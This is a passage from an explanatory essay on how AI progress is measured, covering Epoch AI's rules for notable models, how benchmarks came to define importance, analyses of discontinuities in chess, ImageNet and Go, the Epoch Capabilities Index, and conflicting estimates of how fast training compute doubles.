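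Tuning was another source of uncertainty. Mnih's team chose DQN's settings through informal trials on five of the games, then used them for all 49. This was a fair test of generality, but it disadvantaged rival methods if they ran with the same settings. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this point about their own comparison, and tuning Double DQN raised its median score from 88% to 117% in the test with human starting positions. They also evaluated each network every million steps and reported the best version, which tends to give higher scores than reporting the last one.

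OpenAI Five was too expensive to repeat often. In four short, small-scale runs with identical settings, its rating varied modestly, by about 2 points on a scale where an 8.3-point lead corresponds to winning 80% of games. Those runs give little evidence of how much the results of ten months of training would vary. Berner and colleagues admit that they set many details for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. Before The International, they frantically changed the learning rate by hand, and they later concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose it. They also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's weights to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version, and they could not explain why.

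Evaluation has since become stricter. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed that Atari games should repeat the program's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever it chooses next, which makes memorised sequences unreliable. They also recommended reporting average scores during training instead of the best version's score. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues ran several Atari programs 100 times each and found that comparisons based on a few runs were often misleading. They recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Many researchers now use these methods, though large training runs are still often too expensive to repeat.

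### Language models as players

DQN, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed separate training for each game. General-purpose language models can attempt a game without game-specific training, though their training data may include guides to it. *VideoGameBench* (2025), by Alex Zhang and colleagues, tested such models on popular games of the 1990s using only the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% when the game paused while the model generated each response, so slowness was only part of the problem. These models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

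In May 2025 the same model finished *Pokémon Blue*, a game that moves only when the player acts. The first run took 813 hours and a second took about 406, according to Google's report on Gemini 2.5. People usually need a few dozen. An independent engineer had written software that gave the model information from the game's memory and let it use extra copies of itself to plan routes and solve puzzles. The engineer kept changing this software during the first run, so only the second run tested a fixed system.

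## How do list makers decide what counts as a milestone?

Few timelines include every system described so far, and most of their makers do not explain their choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, does publish its selection rules. Its database contains more than 3,500 machine learning models from 1950 onwards. Researchers and journalists use the data to chart the field's history, so the rules also affect their graphs.

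### A database with written rules

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives the rules as of June 2026. To enter the database, a model needs reliable documentation and a learning component, and somebody must actually have trained it. Epoch's staff then mark it as notable if it has at least one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
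- more than a million users a month
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- some other claim that the staff consider at least as strong

The rules leave a lot of room for judgement, even though they include numerical thresholds. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has, for example, 100 citations, or ten submissions from at least three research groups. Without a benchmark, the staff can accept other convincing evidence that a model was the best of its time. The historical significance criterion covers methods, including many early neural networks, that did worse than their rivals but influenced later work.

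One of Epoch's examples is SNARC, a learning machine from the early 1950s. It qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine doesn't qualify, because it contains no trained model. A dataset such as ImageNet can't qualify either, however influential it was.

The table shows how the rules apply to five landmarks. The last column shows whether each appears in Epoch AI's table of models, which was published with a study of training hardware.

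| Landmark | Did it learn? | Best claim to be notable | In the hardware table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Yes | Historical significance | Yes |
| LSTM | Yes | Citations | Yes |
| Deep Blue | Barely | Historical significance | Yes |
| Watson | Yes, in part | Historical significance | No |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Training cost | Yes |

Whether TD-Gammon was the state of the art depends on the version. The database dates it to May 1992, when the version without hand-crafted features only matched Neurogammon, the earlier champion program. So its influence on later work is a safer reason to include it.

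LSTM easily passes the citation test today. In 1997 it had no citations or users and had solved only artificial tasks, so it would have been listed only if a staff member had chosen to include it. Lists made under these rules therefore reflect what people later found important, which may differ from what impressed people at the time.

OpenAI Five probably meets the cost criterion. Epoch lists 1,536 processors for it, and training took ten months. At an assumed 50 cents per processor-hour, running all of them throughout would cost about $5.6 million, and running a third of them would still cost over $1 million. Whether it was also the state of the art is a matter of judgement, because *Dota 2* had no standard benchmark and the program played a restricted version of the game.

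Deep Blue and Watson are the hardest cases. Deep Blue learned almost nothing, so a strict reader of the rules would exclude it, and its entry has no figure for training compute. Watson meets the learning rule more clearly because it learned how to weight its evidence, yet the hardware table includes Deep Blue and omits Watson. The table has only about 120 of the database's 215 models from before 2010, so Watson may appear elsewhere in the database. Even so, Deep Blue seems to have been included more for its fame than for meeting the learning rule.

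### The rules change as well

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last revised in February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and did not list cost or staff discretion among its criteria. The 2026 documentation raised the threshold to 5,000, but the Epoch AI data page still gave 1,000. A paper with 3,000 citations that met no other criterion would be notable only according to the data page.

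The definition of a "frontier model" varies too. The data page includes any model that was among the top ten in training compute when it was released, whereas Epoch AI's *Records* includes only the top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists several changes to the documentation between 2024 and July 2025, but not the higher citation threshold, which may have come later.

These differences matter little for famous systems such as AlexNet, but they could change the status of many lesser-known ones. The citation rule is also hard to apply uniformly. *Records* gives a total of 3,731 models, but only 1,484 (40%) have a citation count. The staff have marked 1,128 models as notable.

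### Why a count per year can't show acceleration

In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. That is fewer than four a year for the first 60 years and about 200 a year since. A graph of these numbers would seem to show a sharp acceleration.

Much of the increase comes from how Epoch AI finds models. Epoch describes its coverage before 2010 as "quite sparse" and took those entries mainly from textbooks and reviews. For recent years, its staff follow the news and company announcements and run an automated search for new models every week. A minor language model from 2025 has a good chance of being found within months, but a similar program from 1995 is in the database only if someone later mentioned it in a book.

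The number of models in a list is the number that existed multiplied by the share the list makers found. Suppose researchers produced 100 important models every year, and the list makers found 4 from 1995 and 80 from 2025. The count would rise twentyfold even though yearly output had stayed the same. The share for each period is unknown, so nobody can calculate the true number from the count.

Counting only notable models doesn't solve the problem, because several of the criteria favour recent work:

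- Very few early models could have cost $1 million to train. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors for less than a week.
- Before the web, hardly any program could have had a million users a month.
- Each new benchmark creates another record to hold, so the number of state-of-the-art models can grow even if progress on each task stays the same.
- A larger field produces more citations per important paper. This partly offsets the disadvantage of very recent papers, which have had little time to collect any.

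The entries also differ greatly in how much work they represent. The hardware table lists dropout, which AlexNet used to reduce overfitting, four times on the same day in 2012, once for each of four datasets. It lists ResNet three times on one day in 2015. TD-Gammon, which took years of work and several versions, has one entry. Even a complete list would therefore need weighted entries before a count could measure progress.

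### Four lists and ten landmarks

Other list makers have different purposes. OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute, for instance, included well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. The next table compares Epoch's hardware table with three general histories: an online encyclopedia's timeline of AI, IBM's *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024), and the textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*.

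| Landmark | Database | Encyclopedia | Company history | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LSTM, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watson, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DQN, 2013 | Yes | No | No | No |
| ResNet, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
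| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **6** | **3** |

LSTM and AlexNet are the only milestones that all four sources include. The textbook's total is low partly because strict counting excludes its citations of a 1998 paper by LeCun's group and a 2017 paper on a successor to AlphaGo. The textbook also has the least space and organizes its history by ideas. For example, it mentions temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, but not TD-Gammon or DQN, the programs that made them famous.

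Mucci and colleagues include IBM's two televised victories, as one might expect of a company history. They leave out TD-Gammon, which was also IBM's but never beat a champion in front of an audience, so loyalty to the company can't fully explain their choices. Their history has entries for *Gulliver's Travels*, the toy robot Furby and the humanoid robot Sophia, but none for the 2017 transformer paper, although the GPT models it covers at length are transformers.

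Lists can also include the same event for different reasons. Mucci and colleagues took Watson's win to show that AI had become better at understanding language. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* mentions it because Watson analysed questions in a similar way to CHAT-80, a 1982 program that answered geography questions.

Dates vary too. The database puts OpenAI Five in December 2019, when the paper about it appeared, eight months after the system beat OG. It dates "AlphaGo Lee" to 27 January 2016, although the match against Lee Sedol took place in March.

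Agreement between lists is only moderate evidence that a milestone is important, because list makers read the same books and often each other's lists. Epoch, for example, took its early entries from textbooks. The lists may also all omit the same people and failures.

### How benchmarks came to define importance

Epoch's rule about state-of-the-art performance follows a habit that AI researchers acquired in the late 1980s. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this habit to DARPA, the US defence research agency that had long been the field's main funder. Their history draws on archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers.

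Until the 1980s, DARPA gave leading researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, and according to a history DARPA commissioned, they looked for clues in the speakers' body language and even their perspiration. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, and each group demonstrated its approach on small problems it had chosen itself. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

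In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would build programs to transcribe recordings that were new to the programs, and the team with the most accurate one would win the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had only two entries, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model that learned from data, built by the company BBN. The Markov model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the Markov model won again, this time by a clear margin.

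Some linguists who had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering" now had to explain why their own programs made more mistakes. The format spread to text, images and other fields. Researchers began to keep public rankings of the best scores, called leaderboards. A record score on a benchmark gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the leading conferences.

### Did benchmarks speed up the field or narrow it?

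Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks sped up research, because anyone could see whether an idea worked without waiting years for theorists and reviewers to agree, but also narrowed it, because they rewarded only accuracy. A researcher who needs a record is safest making a small improvement to the current record holder. An approach that is easier to understand, or that needs less data or electricity, gets no credit for this on the leaderboard. Machine learning papers used to print learning curves, which show how accuracy depends on the number of training examples, but tables of final scores have largely replaced them.

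They see the result as a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. In their data from 14 leading conferences, the rate of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for four other approaches stayed about the same. Because the field was growing fast, the share of papers on those four approaches shrank.

The data show that the field narrowed, but they are weak evidence that benchmarks were the cause. Researchers would also have moved to deep learning if it worked better on the problems they cared about. Moreover, benchmarks had been common for about two decades before 2013, and during those years support vector machines, decision trees, Bayesian networks and neural networks all had periods of success. Koch and Peterson recognise this, and say that limited data and computing power had kept the approaches roughly equal, while theory and peer review still rewarded qualities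 other than accuracy. In their account, benchmarks led to a monoculture only once graphics processors, huge datasets and rich technology companies gave one approach a lasting advantage.

There is also a good case that benchmarks made the field more open. A server scored ImageNet entries, so it did not matter that neural networks were unfashionable. Without a shared test, Krizhevsky's team would have had to persuade sceptics by argument, which neural network researchers had been trying to do for years with little success. Benchmarks also make it harder to exaggerate results, because a group cannot choose only the examples on which its program does well.

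Yann LeCun has defended the emphasis on results over theory. In 2017, two prize-winning researchers compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. LeCun replied that rejecting better methods for lack of a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture has brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence than free exploration did, but nobody knows what a more varied field would have achieved with the same money and computers.

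### What a score can support

Even a perfectly fair contest measures performance on one dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a framework from psychology, where researchers have long debated what an intelligence test measures. They write the basic idea as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. The scores and the assumptions together imply the conclusion, but the scores alone usually don't. The two philosophers distinguish five steps:

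| Step | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other benchmarks | Results are similar across datasets and ways of scoring |
| Conceptualisation | It will do as well on the task in general | The benchmark represents the task |
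| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are varied, the data plentiful and the relevant facts recorded |
| Decision | People should use it for a certain purpose | Its use is beneficial, fair and free of harmful side effects |

Researchers had used the same ImageNet pictures for years, so they might have adapted their designs to those particular pictures. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for more recent models, which would not be expected if adaptation had caused it. Recht's team therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were assembled.

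Other studies found the same pattern. When Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image collections, the models' ranking hardly changed. On ImageNot, an alternative dataset, six well-known designs brought improvements similar to those on ImageNet. But absolute scores often fell sharply after small changes to the pictures.

The scoring rule is another weakness. Under the top-5 rule, a program shown a photograph of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan." A program that names two other kinds of schnauzer and correctly identifies a mailbox and a street sign in the background gets none. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. When experts allowed several labels per picture, the differences between models shrank.

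Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can support claims about which models are better at classifying images, but that its error rates don't carry over to image classification in general. This supports Epoch's rule, because being the state of the art depends on how a model ranks against other models. Timelines that date "human-level" vision to 2015 have less support, because they compare a model's error rate with a person's, and the evidence for stable rankings comes only from comparisons between models. People and networks fail on different pictures, so a new test set could easily change which of them does better.

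Low scores are also easy to misread. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used data on more than 4,200 families to predict how children's lives would turn out by the age of 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would lose a job. These scores might mean that life is unpredictable, or that the survey was too small or missed something important. Similarly, DQN's failure on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* did not mean that no program could solve it.

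Matches against champions meet even the first set of assumptions poorly. ImageNet's test has about 100 pictures for each of its 1,000 categories, whereas Deep Blue's 1997 match had only six games, all against Garry Kasparov, who was not chosen at random from strong players.

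## Were the breakthroughs as sudden as they look?

A match against a champion ends in a win or a loss, so a program that improves a little every year can seem to arrive all at once. The Elo scale makes it possible to calculate how strong this effect is. It predicts a player's average score per game from the difference in ratings:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
```

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A program rated 100 points below the champion has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.25), which is about 1/2.78, or 36%. At 100 points above, its expected score is 64%. The last column of the table gives the program's chance of winning a best-of-five match if no game ends in a draw.

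| Program's rating minus champion's | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| −300 | 15% | 3% |
| −200 | 24% | 9% |
| −100 | 36% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +100 | 64% | 75% |
| +200 | 76% | 91% |

Suppose the program gains 50 points a year, so that each row comes two years after the one above. In the four years from −100 to +100, its chance of winning rises from one in four to three in four, although it improves no faster than before. A timeline would probably record only the first victory, whose date depends partly on luck. If the program played one match at each of the first three levels, where it is still the weaker player, it would have about a one in three chance of winning at least one.

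Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6 against Kasparov in 1996 and 3½ out of 6 in 1997. By the Elo formula, those scores would put the machine about 120 rating points below him in the first match and 60 above him in the second. Six games are too few to establish either number, but a gain of about 180 points is enough to turn a clear defeat into a famous win.

### Measuring a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group looked for jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of earlier progress. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800:

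```
jump = (800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years
```

The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. Its researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found at least one large, clear jump in 12 of them. It treats this share as an upper limit because it deliberately picked cases that appeared to have jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, which found 12 with big jumps. It estimates that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

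The collection includes two trends from AI, chess ratings and ImageNet errors. Neither contained a jump of even ten years.

### Chess ratings and AlexNet

The chess data come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from a straight line was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. Part of the jump came from the test itself, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, showed a smaller but still large rise.

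These ratings are good evidence that chess software improved steadily. They can't show whether Deep Blue was ahead of its time, because it ran on 480 special chips and the association tests programs on ordinary computers.

There is much less evidence on AlexNet. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so the earlier trend rests on only two winning error rates, 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet then reached 16.4%. The size of the jump also depends on whether the drop in error is measured in percentage points or proportionally, because halving a small error may be as hard as halving a large one.

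| Scale | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 years |

In the first row, 9.4 / 2.4 gives 3.9 years of progress in one year, a jump of 2.9 years. The three results match the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports. But if the 2011 winner had done slightly worse, with an error of 27.2%, the jumps would be about 10, 13 and 18 years, and AlexNet would count as a moderate discontinuity on at least two of the three scales. The finding of "no jump over ten years" is correct arithmetic, but it assumes a trend that two data points can't establish.

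The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 9% of its previous value in 2011, then by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the same pattern in superconductors, where a new class of materials brought a new rate of progress as well as a jump.

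### Was AlphaGo ahead of its time?

Go has no long series of ratings like the Swedish one, so estimates of earlier progress rely on scattered games against people. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects such games from 1989 onwards and works out each program's rank from the handicaps. In late 1997, three trainee professionals from Taiwan gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap. Two lost and one won, which suggests that Handtalk's rank was about 6 kyu. The graph does not adjust for hardware, even though programs at one event in 2014 ran on two-core laptops and AlphaGo played Fan Hui with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors.

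How far AlphaGo departed from the trend was one subject of an online discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, who write about the risks of advanced AI. Paul Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, as he thinks most technologies have, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Christiano's first estimate was in handicap stones:

- Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 they had reached 4 or 5 dan.
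- The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger, after about four years. One of those stones came from extra computing power during play.
- AlphaGo Zero gained about 8 more stones by 2017, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. Computing power explained perhaps 3 of them, leaving it about six years early.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, because a stone might mean something different among professionals than among amateurs. He argued that people who like smooth graphs can usually find a measure that makes the past look predictable, and he considered going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he also repeated the calculation in Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier rate was about 200 points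 a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years early. After allowing for hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate rating differences, he settled on a final estimate of "probably 10 years ahead".

Christiano's final estimate was therefore close to AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity and well above his first, so the objection about units had some merit. The choice of baseline matters just as much. From 2006, when tree search arrived, to 2012, programs gained about nine stones, or 1.5 a year. By Christiano's conversion, AlphaGo Zero's 3,200 points are about 14 stones, which at that rate would put it only about four years early.

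On either baseline, the program that beat Fan Hui was close to the trend. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated Go ratings and expected programs to overtake people within four years. He was off by one year. It was more surprising how far DeepMind's programs surpassed human level in the following two years. Timelines usually give the match against Lee Sedol much more space than AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaGo Zero departed further from the trend.

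### Better ideas or bigger machines?

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match against Lee, Brundage (2016) argues that much of the gain came from resources. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the latest Zen. In DeepMind's tests, adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Even so, Facebook's program gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, reportedly helped by neural networks, briefly ranked 7 dan in January 2016.

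DeepMind's own experiments suggest that hardware doesn't explain all of the progress. On a single machine, removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 800 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest hardware tested. AlphaGo Zero then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 of Google's specialised chips instead of 48. Training it took a lot of computation, so hardware still mattered, but extra computing power during play can't explain that result.

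The two explanations also depend on each other. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs of the time had no good way to use them. Tree search allowed programs to benefit from faster processors, and neural networks then made graphics processors useful as well. Brundage is probably right that a comparison on equal hardware would show a smaller leap in 2015. But an unusually large investment explains a jump without making it smaller, and a forecaster who followed only the ratings would still have missed it. The role of investment does suggest that such jumps are more likely in neglected problems than in ones that many well-funded teams already work on.

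### From beginner to champion

Another measure of suddenness is how long programs took to cross the range of human ability, which in Go was more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and dates superhuman play to 2017. The later date rests partly on AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 result against Master, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie three times. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points, so Ke would have been stronger than AlphaGo Zero only if he were more than 360 points stronger than Master.

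AI Impacts estimates that the same progress took three years on ImageNet, from 2012 to 2015. Brundage found that programs were roughly as good as people at Atari games only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, the median score was well above the human level and the mean was about six times that level.

The human range is defined differently for each task, so these numbers don't show that progress became ten times faster. In Go, it runs from a novice to the best of millions of players, many of whom have trained since childhood. On ImageNet, it runs from the median of five volunteers to one researcher who had practised on 500 pictures. The Atari standard was a tester with two hours' practice per game. If millions of people had competed at labelling images for centuries, the ImageNet range would probably have a higher top and have taken AI longer to cross. The Atari result is also for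 a typical game, and AI didn't reach the human standard on the hardest games until 2020.

### How a choice of measure makes or hides a jump

Grace gives several examples from outside AI in which the size of a jump depends on what people measure:

- **A threshold.** Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year, but none could enter the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. In 1919 a converted bomber made the crossing about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. On the record for carrying a military load, this was a jump of 351 years. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, with the same range, would have been only about six years ahead of ships.
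- **The size of the task.** The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a message of 140 characters it was a jump of over 2,000 years, but a ship was quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.
- **The assumed trend.** The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was 400 years early if ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially. On a curve that steepens the way warship sizes actually had, it was 11 or 13 years early.

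Timelines that record only victories over champions hide gradual progress. Chess programs improved for decades before one beat the world champion in 1997. Looking only at full-board Go hides progress in a similar way, because programs were already strong on the 9 by 9 board while professionals still beat them easily on the full one.

A measure can also hide a sudden improvement. An average over many Atari games barely changes when a program scores its first points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a benchmark can't show any change while every program scores 0% or every program scores 100%.

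### Continuous measures in 2026

GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this example to explain why they combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. It assumes that

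```
score = σ( α · (C − D) )
```

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function used in LSTM's gates. If α is 1 and a model's capability rises one unit at a time from 3 below the difficulty to 3 above, its score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Steady improvement again looks slow, then sudden, then slow. The Elo formula describes the same curve, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. A computer estimates the C, D and α values together from the published scores, which works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks.

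The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since that release. Among models without this ability, the best score had risen by 6 points a year.

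A list of releases could not show this change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures and found strong evidence of it in three, with both a one-off jump and a steeper trend. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. The other three cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers during training, so other abilities may not have accelerated. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with the rate rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

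The index can also be used to measure how surprising a new record is. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The September trend predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. The model was about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend and near the top of that range. Even this small lead is uncertain, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but by November its score was 169.

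Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three behind in software engineering. A smooth index also doesn't show when a model becomes good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.

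## Does the choice of milestones change the measured trend?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Researchers can often estimate it from a published paper, and it means the same thing for an image network as for a Go program, so it is a good test of how much a trend depends on the choice of milestones. Three analyses published between 2018 and 2022 found that training compute had a doubling time of 3.4 months, about six months, and more than two years, respectively.

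### Two estimates for AlexNet

The fastest of these figures comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which also explains how to make such estimates. One method counts the operations in the network, and the other works from the hardware and the training time. For AlexNet, the two calculations are:

```
counting:  1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3
           ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations
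hardware:  2 processors × 1.58 trillion per second × 5.5 days × 0.33
           ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations
```

In the first calculation, the factor of 2 is there because each of the 0.75 billion steps per image consists of a multiplication and an addition. The factor of 3 covers computing the output and then backpropagation, which takes about twice as much work. In the second calculation, 1.58 trillion operations per second is the top speed of each graphics processor, and OpenAI assumed that training ran at a third of that speed.

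OpenAI reports the results as 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs above give 0.0056 and 0.0057.) One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly affect the trend. By its estimates, AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 18 doublings. An error of a factor of three would add or remove fewer than two doublings.

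### Three doubling times

OpenAI based its trend on 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a dataset of 123 systems from 1952 onwards, using criteria similar to those of Epoch AI's database. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added seven later systems to OpenAI's list to see whether the trend had continued.

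| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 200,000 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 of the 123 | 2010–2022 | about 6 months | about 1,000 times |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's list plus 7 | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | less than 6 times |

Five years allows 17 to 18 doublings at OpenAI's rate, ten at a rate of one every six months, and at most two and a half at Lyzhov's rate. A reader who treated OpenAI's rate as a general law would expect about 200 times as much growth as a reader who did the same with the six-month rate.

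### Why the results differ

OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time was reasonable for the years it covered. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 6.2, across 31 systems from almost the same period, between AlexNet and AlphaZero. In a summary of the study, Epoch AI (2022) suggests that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure were biased towards rapid growth by a factor of about two. This bias would come mainly from applying the figure to other years, rather than from OpenAI's small sample.

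For the 62 systems from AlphaZero to early 2022, compute doubled every 4.5 months. The two periods together give a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone. This is possible because the first period's trend line ends at about 10²¹ operations, while the second's starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. The AlphaGo systems pull up the end of the first line because they used exceptional amounts of compute for their time.

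A single system that used an unusually large amount of compute makes growth look faster if it comes at the end of the period and slower if it comes at the beginning. Suppose researchers build one important system a year for five years, each with ten times the compute of the one before, so that compute doubles every 3.6 months. If the last system had used ten times more compute than it did, a line fitted to the five points would give a doubling time of 3.0 months. If the first had instead used ten times more, the line would give 4.5 months.

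AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the period OpenAI studied and near the beginning of Lyzhov's. The largest system Lyzhov found in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but it doubled less than once in the next three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required training a system with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Cost was therefore an obstacle to continued growth, but the slowdown also looks sharper because the comparison starts from a system as extreme as AlphaGo Zero.

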